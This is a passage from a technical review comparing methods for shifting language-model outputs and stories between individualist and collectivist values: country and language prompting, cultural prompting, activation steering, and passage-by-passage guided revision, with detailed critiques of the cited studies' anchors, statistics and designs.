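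Guided revision changes only selected passages, while a direct request lets the model rewrite everything, so the two methods may change the register by different amounts. Guided revision therefore needs a separate control, and a fair one would have the model rewrite the same passages the same number of times, with no mention of individualism or collectivism.

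## Steering in one step: instructions, stated nationality and internal activations

A neutral rewrite can serve as the baseline for any method of steering a model's values. Three methods work in one step, with no draft to revise. The user can ask for a value by name. The user can also name a country or write in its language, and leave the model to infer the values. Researchers with access to the model's internal states can also use activation steering.

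Patil and colleagues tested named values on stories. Nearly all the research on countries, languages and activation steering measures other outputs, usually a model's advice or its answers to survey questions. A model that advises a user to obey her parents will not necessarily give Rosa's neighbours more credit when it rewrites the bakery story.

### An audit of personal advice

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas. In one, a student hates the degree her parents chose and paid for. In others, a newly married woman's husband wants her to give up her career, and an eldest child has a job offer abroad while the parents are ageing. Each prompt ended with "What should I do?" and came in up to four versions:

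- English, with no country named
- the country's main language, with no country named
- the country's main language, with the sentence "I am from" and the country's name
- English, with the same sentence

The first version ran only once per model and dilemma, as the baseline for the United States. The other three ran for nine more countries, bringing the total to 840 responses. Two LLM judges, with no human raters, scored each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and their scores correlated at 0.575.

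Jeripity Venkata then compared each score with an "anchor", the country's average answer to a related question in the World Values Survey, rescaled to run from 1 to 5. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the anchors. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini.

The table shows the average advice score for each country. Averaging the audit's anchors over the ten dilemmas gives the last two columns.

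| Country | Local language only | Local language and country | English and country | Average anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 | 2.05 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 2.76 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 2.50 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 | 3.24 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 | 2.22 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 | 3.51 | +0.7 |
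| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.34 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.52 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 | 4.11 | −0.4 |

The audit's abstract names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but its tables imply larger gaps for Russia, China and Brazil than for India.

### What the country and the language changed

English advice with no country named scored 4.23 on average. Naming a country in English lowered the average to 3.71, and all three models moved towards collectivism. The shift was largest for Gemini, at 1.2 standard deviations, and about half that for the other two. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude's shift included zero, partly because the baseline had only ten responses per model.

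The judges' prompt also named the user's country, so a judge might have scored the same advice differently after learning that it was for a Nigerian. The results for Nigeria help check this, because the audit used English as its local language. Nigeria's "local language only" prompts were the same as the American baseline, and the scores were almost the same too (4.17 and 4.23). Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score to about 3.8, which is good evidence that the sentence changed the advice itself.

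When the prompt was in the local language, naming the country made the advice more collectivist for seven of the nine countries but slightly more individualist for Brazil and Germany. In English, "I am from Germany" produced the most individualist advice in the table. The models apparently responded to what they associated with each country.

To isolate the effect of language, Jeripity Venkata compared the two versions that named the country. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, but this difference was not statistically significant. These effects are small, and with three tests the p-values of 0.017 for Claude and 0.034 for Gemini are not strong evidence. Some of the difference could come from the wording of the translations, which were made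 with Google Translate. Still, anyone who steers stories in several languages should probably make a neutral rewrite in each language.

### The Japan reversal

Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the anchor, by 0.43 points. This was true of all three models. Jeripity Venkata argues that the models had learned an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented, while the survey shows a secular society that accepts divorce and questions authority.

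However, the advice for Japan was not unusual. With the country named in English, it scored 3.50, the same as for China and Mexico. Japan stands out because its anchor is the highest, so the stereotype explanation depends on what the anchors measure. In the World Values Survey questionnaire, four of the five questions are not about the topics the audit gives them.

| Question | Topic according to the audit | What the question asks | Dilemmas it was used for |
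|---|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in your life | Seeing a therapist; missing a religious event for work |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women | Eldest child moving abroad; reporting a relative |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Leaving a degree; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor |
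| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | Wife's career |

The values suggest that the audit used data from the wrong question, rather than using the right data and misprinting the question numbers. Japan has the most individualist "divorce" anchor, at 5.00. According to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue entry for the Japanese data, 80.6 per cent of respondents said that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing and only 1.8 per cent said it would be good. We would expect an extreme score for Japan if the anchor came from the question about respect for authority.

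The audit's largest gap for any dilemma was on a wife's career, where it reports that the advice was 1.85 points too individualist. That figure probably comes from a comparison with confidence in universities. The survey has much better questions for some of the dilemmas. One asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which is almost exactly the eldest child's problem. Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o match the dilemmas to the five topics, and it mostly agreed with the audit's choices. This checked the choice of topics, but not whether the question numbers belonged to those topics.

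The scaling of the anchors is also doubtful. They look more like positions relative to other countries, with 1 for the lowest and 5 for the highest, than averages on each question's scale. The audit explains Japan's anchor of 5.00 as an average at the end of the scale, but that would require every Japanese respondent to call greater respect for authority a bad thing. Applying the audit's formula to the real answers gives about 4.6. Similarly, China's anchor of 1.00 for Q71 would mean that every respondent there had a great deal of confidence in the government, and Mexico's 5.00 would mean that no respondent there had any.

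If so, the gap of 0.76 is hard to interpret, because it is the difference between an average advice score of 3.81, on a scale where 3 means balanced, and an average anchor of 3.05, on a scale that only ranks countries. For four of the ten dilemmas, Japan's anchor is 5.00, the top of the scale, so any advice scoring below the maximum counted as too collectivist. Jeripity Venkata found the same reversal without the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, but two of the other seven also had an anchor of 5.00.

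The word "outdated" is questionable too. In IHSN's *World Values Survey 2010, Wave 6* (2021), Japan's average answer on respect for authority was 2.73, where 3 means "bad thing". The 2019 average was 2.79, so this attitude was already common nine years earlier. The models may still reflect a stereotype of Japan, perhaps an older one, but the audit doesn't establish that.

These problems don't affect the comparisons between prompts or the high scores for English advice, because neither depends on the anchors. The high scores may partly reflect details in the dilemmas, though. The wife says she doesn't want to give up her career, and a doctor has recommended that the person with anxiety see a therapist. Advice that supports them scores as individualist, but it may also be good advice.

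### Cultural prompting

In the audit, the user stated a nationality, whereas cultural prompting instructs the model to adopt a particular country's culture. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested cultural prompting on eight models with Hofstede's 24-question survey, which gives scores on six dimensions, including individualism. Each model completed the survey 50 times with no country named and 50 times for each of six countries. They then added up the differences between the model's six scores and the country's published ones, so a lower total meant a closer match.

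When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Cultural prompting reduced the total distance across the six countries for seven models but increased it for Llama 3.1. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the newer models, the total fell from 1,037 to 792. Japan and China became easier to match, but no model came close to China, even though two of the models were Chinese.

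Prompting for France had the strangest effect, increasing the models' total distance from France by 14 per cent and bringing them closer to the United States. All eight models ended up nearer to the American scores than to the French ones. A user who names a country may therefore get a generic version of "Western" values instead of that country's own.

The models matched the published scores best on individualism. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to steer it, but the individualism score depends on just four questions, including how important it is to have job security and work that family and friends respect. This match is therefore weak evidence that a model could tell a French story differently from an American one.

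In a companion study, Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, separated the language from the country, as the audit did. They gave six models the survey in English and in Simplified Chinese, and measured the total distance from China's scores:

| Prompt | Total distance from China |
|---|---|
| English | 1,350 |
| Simplified Chinese | 1,145 |
| English, prompted for China | 948 |
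| Simplified Chinese, prompted for China | 1,059 |

Naming China in English reduced the distance by 30 per cent, twice as much as switching to Chinese did and more than doing both did. The audit also found that the stated country mattered more than the language, although it measured advice and this study measured survey answers. The survey questions were about what "the average person" feels, so a model could do well by predicting how Chinese people tend to answer, without giving more collectivist advice.

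### How activation steering works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Activation steering changes these numbers directly:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in the value but are otherwise as similar as possible. For example, both might describe a job offer abroad, with one person accepting it and the other staying to look after her parents.
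2. Run the texts through the model and record the hidden states.
3. Subtract the average state for the collectivist texts from the average for the individualist ones. The result is a direction, v.
4. Choose the layers where adding the direction has the most effect.
5. While the model writes, add the direction to its hidden state, h, multiplied by a chosen strength, α:

new h = h + αv

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. If the individualist texts average (3, 1) and the collectivist texts average (1, 2), the direction is their difference, (2, −1). Adding the direction with a strength of 0.5 changes a state of (2, 2) to (3, 1.5), closer to the individualist average. A strength of −0.5 changes it to (1, 2.5), closer to the collectivist average.

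The strength is a number that researchers can adjust, unlike a word such as "slightly", and setting it to zero gives them a neutral rewrite for comparison. However, the method needs access to the model's internal states, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

A direction calculated from averages may also include other differences between the two sets of texts, such as tone. A sparse autoencoder is meant to reduce this problem. It is a second network that translates each hidden state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one idea. Researchers look for features that are active much more often in one set of texts than in the other, then steer with a single feature.

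### A pilot on individualism and collectivism

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, used this feature method mainly for personality traits but also ran a small pilot on individualism and collectivism. They took 16 statements from a psychological questionnaire and had a language model write 20 scenarios for each, with an individualist and a collectivist reaction to every scenario, for a total of 320 pairs. They searched an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 for features that distinguished the reactions, checked the candidates with a single question, and steered with strengths from −20 to +20.

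The published results are excerpts from the model's answers about whether independence or interdependence matters more. Without steering, the model called both crucial but favoured interdependence. Steering one feature at +20 made it describe independence and self-reliance as "of paramount importance". At −20, the model still favoured interdependence but no longer gave independence equal prominence. The excerpts therefore show a clear change of position only towards independence.

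The pilot includes no scores, no count of how often steering worked and no stories. It used steering strengths of ±20, four times the ±5 that Zhang and colleagues chose for their personality experiments to limit damage to the model's writing. They don't report whether the writing suffered at the higher strength.

Their work on personality gives two reasons to check such features carefully. One feature was active in 88 per cent of the conscientious reactions and only 10 per cent of the others, yet steering with it hardly changed the model's answers. Evidently, a feature can help identify a trait in text without controlling whether the model expresses it. The researchers also had a language model and three psychologists judge 723 candidate features. The model accepted 286, but the psychologists accepted only 103 of those.

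### Steering with survey dilemmas

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) report the most detailed numbers in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They steered three small models along the two axes that researchers use to map countries in the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to self-expression. Neither axis measures individualism directly, but they include related questions, such as whether children should learn independence or obedience.

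Asking the models survey questions directly worked badly. Llama refused up to 30 per cent of them, and 40 per cent of Qwen's answers were near the middle of the scale. So the researchers wrote 600 dilemmas with two options each. In one, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the change. They used half of the dilemmas to find the directions and half to test them. The score was the probability the model gave to the secular or self-expressive option compared with the other.

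They also tested the dilemmas on people, which the advice audit did not do. Sixty-five Vietnamese participants answered both the survey questions and matching dilemmas. Their survey answers predicted their choices in the dilemmas for six of the ten questions, including the one on independence and obedience.

The researchers tried to move the models towards the average values of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. One prompt only named the country. A longer one gave typical answers to the ten survey questions, such as how important God is to the person. The table shows the distance from India's position on the map, where 0 is an exact match.

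| Model | No steering | Country named | Answers spelled out | Answers spelled out, with activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |

Naming the country significantly reduced the distance in only one of twelve cases across all the models and countries. Spelling out the values helped more, and adding activation steering brought Gemma and Qwen much closer. This is an argument for describing the intended values when asking for a more collectivist story, rather than naming a country and hoping the model associates the right values with it.

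The comparison gives activation steering some advantage, because the researchers chose its strength separately for each model and country, using other dilemmas to find the closest match. Even so, steering didn't always help. For Denmark, the longer prompt alone brought Gemma to within 1.19 of the target, but adding steering increased the distance to 1.63.

The longer prompts also probably contain a mistake. They describe the typical Dane as "not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "not at all happy", which are implausible national averages. The survey codes "very happy" as 1 and "not at all happy" as 4, so the researchers may have read the scale backwards. The combined method used the same descriptions.

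### Side effects of steering values

Dang and colleagues found that steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. They measured this with an entanglement ratio:

E = |unintended change| / |intended change|

With activation steering alone, E was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. For example, a model that moved one point towards self-expression might also move about three-quarters of a point on the traditional–secular axis. These ratios are equivalent to about 0.6 on Chang and colleagues' orthogonality measure. Combining steering with the longer prompt reduced E to 0.53 for Llama but helped the other two models less.

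The researchers point out that the two axes are also correlated among real countries (0.474), so the models may have learned a real pattern. But that is no reason to impose the pattern on every story. A writer might want a deeply religious heroine who defies her village, and steering towards self-expression could also make her less religious.

Steering also made the models slightly worse at other tasks. With activation steering alone, accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 73.4 to 70.7 per cent for Qwen and from 60.8 to 56.4 per cent for Gemma. Adding the longer prompt brought Gemma's accuracy as low as 53 per cent. The researchers didn't test long pieces of writing, where small errors could accumulate.

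Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, steered four somewhat larger models towards twelve "Chinese Social Values", which include patriotism, dedication and harmony but also freedom and equality. Directions calculated from Chinese dilemmas also worked in five other languages. The effect depended heavily on the model. In Chinese, support for the target values rose by almost 20 points from 63.6 for Mistral 7B, but by only 2.4 points from 89 for Qwen2.5 32B.

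It is harder to know which value changed, because the alternative to the Chinese value in each dilemma put short-term or personal gain first. The direction could therefore partly separate decent from selfish behaviour, and steering along it might make a model nicer without making it more collectivist. A contrast between individualism and collectivism should make both options admirable, for example by comparing a daughter who takes a job abroad to pursue her research with one who stays to care for her parents.

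Xu and colleagues added the steering direction only when the model's hidden state was already sufficiently aligned with it. This could leave unrelated passages unchanged, but it can't identify the sentence that gives a hero all the credit or ensure that a necessary event stays in the story.

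## Guided revision: diagnosing a story and rewriting it passage by passage

Unlike activation steering, guided revision starts by looking for the passages that give a story its orientation. In Patil and colleagues' method, a model rates the story, a program uses learned rules to decide which features should change, and the model rewrites only the passages where those features appear. They ran this cycle three times for each story and kept the best-rated version.

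The method is called "abduction-guided". Abduction means reasoning from a result back to its best explanation. For example, a man uses abduction when he comes home to a broken window and muddy footprints and concludes that a burglar has been in. In guided revision, the result is what the user wants, such as an individualist story, and the explanation is the set of changes that would produce it. A heroine who solves the problem alone and wins the medal would explain an individualist rating well, so the revision makes those changes.

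An abduction problem consists of observations, hypotheses and rules that connect them. Here the observations are the story's ratings, the hypotheses are possible changes to its features, and the rules come from other stories. Patil and colleagues call the method "neurosymbolic" because it combines a neural network (the language model) with explicit rules that a person can read.

### Learning rules from other stories

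The first phase needs a corpus, or collection, of stories that already have the target orientation. A language model answers the diagnostic survey for each of them, which gives a rating on each of the survey's 20 features. A program then looks for rules of this form:

If a story has rating r on feature f, it resembles the target corpus with confidence c.

To rebuild the method, a reader can calculate c with the standard formula for the confidence of a rule:

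confidence = (target stories with rating r on f) / (all stories with rating r on f)

Suppose 50 stories have a high rating for self-reliance and 45 of them are individualist. The rule "a story with high self-reliance resembles the individualist corpus" then has a confidence of 45/50, or 0.9.

This formula needs stories of both orientations, because every rule would have a confidence of 1 if all the stories were individualist. The proportions matter too. Patil and colleagues labelled 90 of their 118 stories individualist, so even a rule about an irrelevant feature, such as whether the story mentions rain, would have a confidence of about 0.76. Anyone rebuilding the method should use equal numbers of both kinds of story, or check how far each rule's confidence exceeds the share of target stories in the collection.

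The rules also reflect the corpus they were learned from. Most of the individualist stories in the study are rags-to-riches stories, and rules learned from these would favour a hero who rises through talent and hard work. They would be less useful for other kinds of individualist story.

### The revision loop

The second phase rewrites a new story:

1. Split the story into passages.
2. Have the model answer the survey about the current version.
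3. Use the rules to find the few feature changes that would most increase the story's similarity to the target corpus.
4. Select the passages where those features appear.
5. Have the model rewrite the selected passages, one at a time.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the story has been through three passes.
7. Return the version whose survey answers have the highest median.

The published pseudocode rates the story at the start of each pass but not at the end, so the version from the third and last pass never gets a rating. A reimplementation should add one more rating after that pass so that the program can choose among all four versions, including the original.

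The pseudocode also needs a way to break ties. The median of 20 whole-number answers from 1 to 5 can take only nine values (1, 1.5, 2 and so on), so two versions will often have the same score. Choosing the earlier one makes sense because the model has had fewer chances to damage it. The pseudocode never compares a version with the original story, so a version that omits the ending can still be chosen if its median is higher.

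For each selected passage, the rewriting prompt contains the whole story, its current orientation, the goal of making it more individualistic or collectivistic, and the quoted passage. It instructs the model to output the whole story with only that passage updated, and nothing else, and includes the line "Don't change other parts of the story". The model therefore has to copy all the other passages correctly every time, and the pseudocode includes no check for this.

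### A story in two passes

The story, rules and ratings in this example are all invented. The user wants to make the following collectivist story more individualist, and each sentence counts as one passage:

1. A storm put out the harbour lamp on the night the fishing boats were due.
2. The families met in the chapel and agreed to light a fire on the headland.
3. Ines carried up the first load of driftwood, and the others followed her.
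4. They took turns feeding the fire until dawn.
5. All nine boats came in safely.
6. The harbour master thanked the village and put up a plaque with every family's name.

The example uses only five of the survey's features, to keep it short. Under each rule, a story rated 4 or 5 on a given feature resembles the individualist corpus. The program looks at the rules the story doesn't yet satisfy and picks the two with the highest confidence.

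| Feature | Confidence of the rule | Original | After pass one | After pass two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcoming obstacles alone | 0.90 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Recognition for one person | 0.85 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Decisions by one person | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Personal integrity as a virtue | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Journey of self-discovery | 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Median** | | **2** | **3** | **4** |

In the first pass, the program picks the features about overcoming obstacles and recognition, which appear in sentences 4 and 6. The model rewrites them:

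- Sentence 4: "Ines fed the fire alone until dawn."
- Sentence 6: "The harbour master thanked Ines and put up a plaque with her name."

The median rises from 2 to 3. But in sentence 3 the others still follow Ines up the headland, so a reader might wonder where they went.

In the second pass, the two strongest rules that the story still fails concern decisions and personal integrity. The program selects sentences 2 and 3, and the model rewrites those:

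- Sentence 2: "The families met in the chapel, but Ines had already decided to light a fire on the headland."
- Sentence 3: "She carried up the driftwood herself, because she could not have lived with doing nothing."

The median is now 4, and the rewrite of sentence 3 happens to remove the inconsistency. The storm, the fire and the nine boats remain. The villagers' decision, their night of shared work and their names on the plaque are gone, so the story would fail a checklist that included them.

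A more faithful version could have kept the villagers' work unchanged and described what Ines was thinking as she climbed the headland. In this example, the strongest rules concerned events, so the program changed events first. A list of fixed facts in the rewriting prompt would have ruled out most of these changes.

### How many features to change, and what it costs

The user has to decide how many features to change in each pass. Patil and colleagues found that gains levelled off at two features when they moved stories towards individualism and at three when they moved them towards collectivism. When they changed only one feature, the shift towards collectivism stopped at a neutral score.

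The scores may have levelled off more because of the scale than because of the stories. With three features, the collectivism score reached the maximum of 5, so a fourth feature could not have raised it. The reported increase of 150 per cent implies an original score of 2. Towards individualism, the gain was about 66 per cent, which would fit a rise from 3 to 5.

A median of 5 also requires at least 11 of the 20 answers to be 5, but three passes with three features each can target at most nine. Unless some answers were already 5, the rewrites must have raised ratings on features the rules had not selected, as we would expect from a prompt that asks for a generally "more collectivistic" passage.

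In the invented story, the model rewrote four of the six sentences. In the study, it needed to change a median of about 32 per cent of a story's tokens, which is why Patil and colleagues call the method efficient. But that figure measures how much of the text changes, not how much computation the method uses.

The number of rewriting calls (separate requests to the model) in one pass provably can't exceed the number of tokens in the selected passages. This limit is very loose, because the algorithm makes one call per passage and a passage usually contains many tokens. When GPT-4o moved stories towards individualism, the number of calls rose roughly linearly with the number of selected tokens (R² = 0.843, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

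Each call also makes the model write out the whole story. For a 1,000-word story with four selected passages in each of three passes, that means 12 calls and about 12,000 words of output, compared with one call and about 1,000 words for a direct request. The survey ratings add to these totals. A more efficient design would have the model return only the new passage and have a program insert it. If the four passages made up a third of the story, the output would fall to about 1,000 words over all three passes, and the model could no longer alter the other passages by accident.

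### Earlier critique-and-revise methods

Researchers were asking models to criticise and revise their own text several years before this study. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model answered a request designed to elicit a harmful reply, criticised its answer according to a written principle, and then revised it, up to four times. In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues applied a similar loop to seven tasks, including making code faster and reversing the sentiment of reviews. In code optimisation, the first revision raised the average score from 22 to 27, while the next two added less than a point each. In *RefineBench* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues tested 34 models on 1,000 problems and found that most barely improved over five turns when they had to find their own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gained 1.8 percentage points. When the researchers told the models which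 checklist items they had missed, most of the larger ones scored above 90 per cent by the fifth turn. Patil and colleagues replace the model's open-ended criticism with a fixed survey and learned rules.

### What the rules add

The rewriting prompt includes the passage and the target orientation, but not the feature that the rules selected. In the harbour story, the model would receive an instruction to make "They took turns feeding the fire until dawn" more individualistic, with no mention of self-reliance. The pseudocode does pass the feature to the rewriting step, so the researchers may have intended to use it. If the published prompt is complete, though, the rules determine only which passages the model rewrites.

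Locating passages could still be valuable. The direct request left the sentence "only when all hands dig" unchanged in the spring story, and a model is less likely to skip a sentence that the prompt singles out. But a much simpler program could also single out sentences, by choosing them at random or going through the story in order. To find out what the rules contribute, researchers could compare three versions of the loop:

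- one that rewrites randomly chosen passages
- one that rewrites the same amount of text in passages chosen by the rules
- one that also names the selected feature in the prompt

Patil and colleagues compared guided revision only with the direct request, so their results can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of rewriting one passage at a time.

Would naming the feature help? Madaan and colleagues tested something similar by giving models specific feedback, generic feedback or none. Specific feedback identified a phrase and suggested how to change it, while generic feedback was a broad instruction such as "Improve the efficiency of the code".

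| Task | Score with no feedback | Score with generic feedback | Score with specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal | 0 | 31.2 | 43.2 |
| Acronym generation | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| Code optimisation | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |

Of the tasks tested, sentiment reversal is the most similar to a narrative shift, and specific feedback also helped most on it. Patil and colleagues' prompt is between specific and generic, since it identifies the passage but not the problem. These results might be a reason to name the problem in the prompt too, but the models tested were ChatGPT and GPT-3.5, which are now very old.

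A stronger model may be able to identify the problem without a written diagnosis. *Constitutional AI* compared revisions that followed a written critique with revisions made directly. The critique made small models' replies less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models, which were much weaker than current ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revisions were good.

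Models in Lee and colleagues' study improved a lot when told what was missing, but the feedback came from the same checklist that determined the score, so following it was almost certain to raise the score. The results are therefore weaker evidence for naming the problem than they seem. Guided revision would have the same flaw if the prompt named a survey feature. A model told to show "individual accolades" can add a medal to the story, and the medal will then count towards the survey score.

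Even a correct diagnosis may not lead to a good rewrite. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, used a model to reframe 60 news articles without changing their facts, by altering loaded words, the grammatical prominence of the people involved, or the order of information. Three other models then diagnosed each article's framing and used their own diagnosis to write a version with as little framing as possible. They preserved most of the facts, but reversed only 7.1 per cent of the recorded changes when they correctly identified the type and direction of the framing, and 4.9 per cent otherwise.

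The diagnosis may not have caused the small difference, because stronger framing was easier both to recognise and to reverse. The low percentages probably understate how much the articles improved, since a model could make an article more neutral without reversing any of the recorded changes. Still, models evidently can't be relied on to undo framing that they can name.

In Liu's test, changes to the order of information were the hardest to reverse. A writer could make the harbour story more individualist with such a change, by opening with Ines on the headland and introducing the villagers later, without changing any events. Guided revision can hardly make changes of this kind, because the prompt confines the model to one passage and the loop has no step for moving passages.

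### Other guided methods from 2025 and 2026

No other method from these two years appears to guide a model through shifting existing stories between individualism and collectivism. Several perform parts of this task for other values or other kinds of text.

The closest system is VIVALDI (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026, *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*), which revises a model's advice on dilemmas. For each dilemma, the model first states which of Schwartz's ten values the advice should encourage or discourage. One component then identifies the values in the advice, and another compares them with the stated ones. A planner writes repair instructions for values that are missing, too prominent or contradicted, and a rewriting model follows them. The system keeps the new version only if it matches the stated values at least as well as the best version so far. Unlike Patil and colleagues'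 prompt, these instructions specify what is wrong with the text.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between GPT-4o's stated values and its advice rose from 0.451 to 0.539 after one rewrite and 0.577 after two. The system used the same kind of automatic judge to guide and grade the rewrites, but people also compared the versions without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred the first rewrite to the original advice 68 per cent of the time and the second 65 per cent. People didn't favour the second rewrite more often, despite its higher automatic score, but about 60 comparisons for each version are too few to rule out a small improvement.

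Rakshit and colleagues also tried revising the model's reasoning and then having it write new advice, but the match rose only from 0.432 to 0.444 after two rounds. For advice, at least, revising the finished text worked better than revising the reasoning.

Another method creates its stories from scratch. In *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?*, Liu, Dey and colleagues (2025) had a model write conversations in which the characters hold five assigned values, such as agreeing that work is a duty towards society. GPT-4o checked whether each value was present and whether any character contradicted it. If one did, GPT-4o received the full story and the character's speech and rewrote only the speech to fit the value, as in the cheaper design described above. Even with the value in the instruction, the researchers found that contradictions were easier to detect than to correct. The smaller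 GPT-4o-mini tended to keep the character's original opinion, so they didn't use it for this step.

Methods for political and media bias usually aim for neutral wording or a different style. *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady et al., 2026) presents a toolkit that marks each biased phrase in a text, names the type of bias, explains it and suggests a replacement. An editor can accept or reject each change separately, which would be useful for value framing too. Of the toolkit's two models, the smaller covered more of the biased words (85 against 71 per cent) but was worse at leaving unbiased text alone. A guided method that flags more passages for revision may similarly rewrite some that were fine.

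*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) went beyond neutral wording and prompted OpenAI's o3-mini to give headlines a conservative communication style while preserving the facts. It used a single prompt with no diagnosis or repeated passes, so it is closer to a direct request than to guided revision. It also found that language models overestimated how effective their changes were, which is a reason for caution when a model grades its own rewrites in a loop.

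Training can connect diagnosis and revision more directly than prompting does. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, trained small models to identify the actions that a reply recommends or implies, work out their consequences, and explain which moral principles they violate. They added a final step that uses this diagnosis to decide what to revise, because a model can learn to produce acceptable corrections from surface cues, such as offensive words, without using its diagnosis. Patil and colleagues' loop is open to a similar objection, since the rewriting model is never given the diagnostic findings.

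Repeated rewriting can make a text worse. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran an editing method on arguments for 11 rounds to make them more appropriate. The text drifted towards a generic style and lost fluency and some of the writer's original intent. Three passes should do less damage than 11, but a loop that selects only for orientation could still select the most generic version.

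Working on one passage at a time may also leave the whole story less coherent, as happened when the spring would rise for one person but not for a few. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found that language models editing scientific abstracts improved individual sentences but struggled with overall coherence. The models also raised weak abstracts to an average standard but made strong ones worse. Abstracts are much shorter than most stories and have no plot, so the result may not carry over exactly. An editor using guided revision would still do well to read the whole finished story, since the survey has no question about whether it makes sense.

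## How the direct request and guided revision compare

Patil and colleagues compared guided revision with a direct request on their 118 stories, using GPT-4o, a fast version of Grok-4, Llama-4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They tried to make the 28 collectivist stories more individualist and the 90 individualist stories more collectivist. The one-sentence direct request produced a single version of each story, while guided revision made three passes and kept the version with the best survey score.

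### The results

The table shows how much each method raised the survey score for the target orientation, as an average percentage gain over the original stories. The last two columns are derived from these gains.

| Target | Model | Direct request | Guided revision | Lead of guided revision (percentage points) | Guided final score compared with direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | GPT-4o | 26.73% | 97.12% | 70.4 | 55.5% higher |
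| Individualism | Grok-4 | 61.50% | 94.33% | 32.8 | 20.3% higher |
| Individualism | Llama-4 | 45.76% | 46.54% | 0.8 | 0.5% higher |
| Individualism | DeepSeek-R1 | 56.79% | 71.91% | 15.1 | 9.6% higher |
| Collectivism | GPT-4o | 75.00% | 95.39% | 20.4 | 11.7% higher |
| Collectivism | Grok-4 | 86.63% | 97.32% | 10.7 | 5.7% higher |
| Collectivism | Llama-4 | 71.43% | 85.71% | 14.3 | 8.3% higher |
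| Collectivism | DeepSeek-R1 | 87.67% | 73.68% | −14.0 | 7.5% lower |

Guided revision did better than the direct request in seven of the eight comparisons, although the two methods were nearly equal when Llama-4 rewrote text towards individualism. Averaged over the four models, guided revision led by 30 points towards individualism and 8 points towards collectivism. Without GPT-4o, its lead towards individualism falls to 16 points.

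The guided stories also stayed closer to the wording of the originals. GPT-4o's guided stories diverged 40 per cent less than its direct rewrites when the target was individualism and 36 per cent less when it was collectivism. Llama-4's diverged 49 per cent less when the target was individualism, the only real advantage of guided revision in that comparison. DeepSeek-R1's direct rewrites scored higher on collectivism than its guided stories but diverged considerably more from the originals.

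Patil and colleagues give these averages without confidence intervals or significance tests, so we can't easily tell which leads could be due to chance. As a rough guide, if the difference between the two methods' gains had a standard deviation of 50 points from story to story, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 19 points for the 28 collectivist stories and 10 points for the 90 individualist ones. The leads of GPT-4o and Grok-4 towards individualism would then be clear, but DeepSeek-R1's would not.

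### What the percentages mean

The paper's abstract reports that guided revision with GPT-4o beat the direct request by 55.88 per cent towards individualism. This roughly matches the percentage difference between the final scores. If the average original score is set to 1, the direct request ends at 1.27 and guided revision at 1.97, which is about 55 per cent higher. The gains over the original score differ by 70 percentage points, and guided revision's gain is 3.6 times as large.

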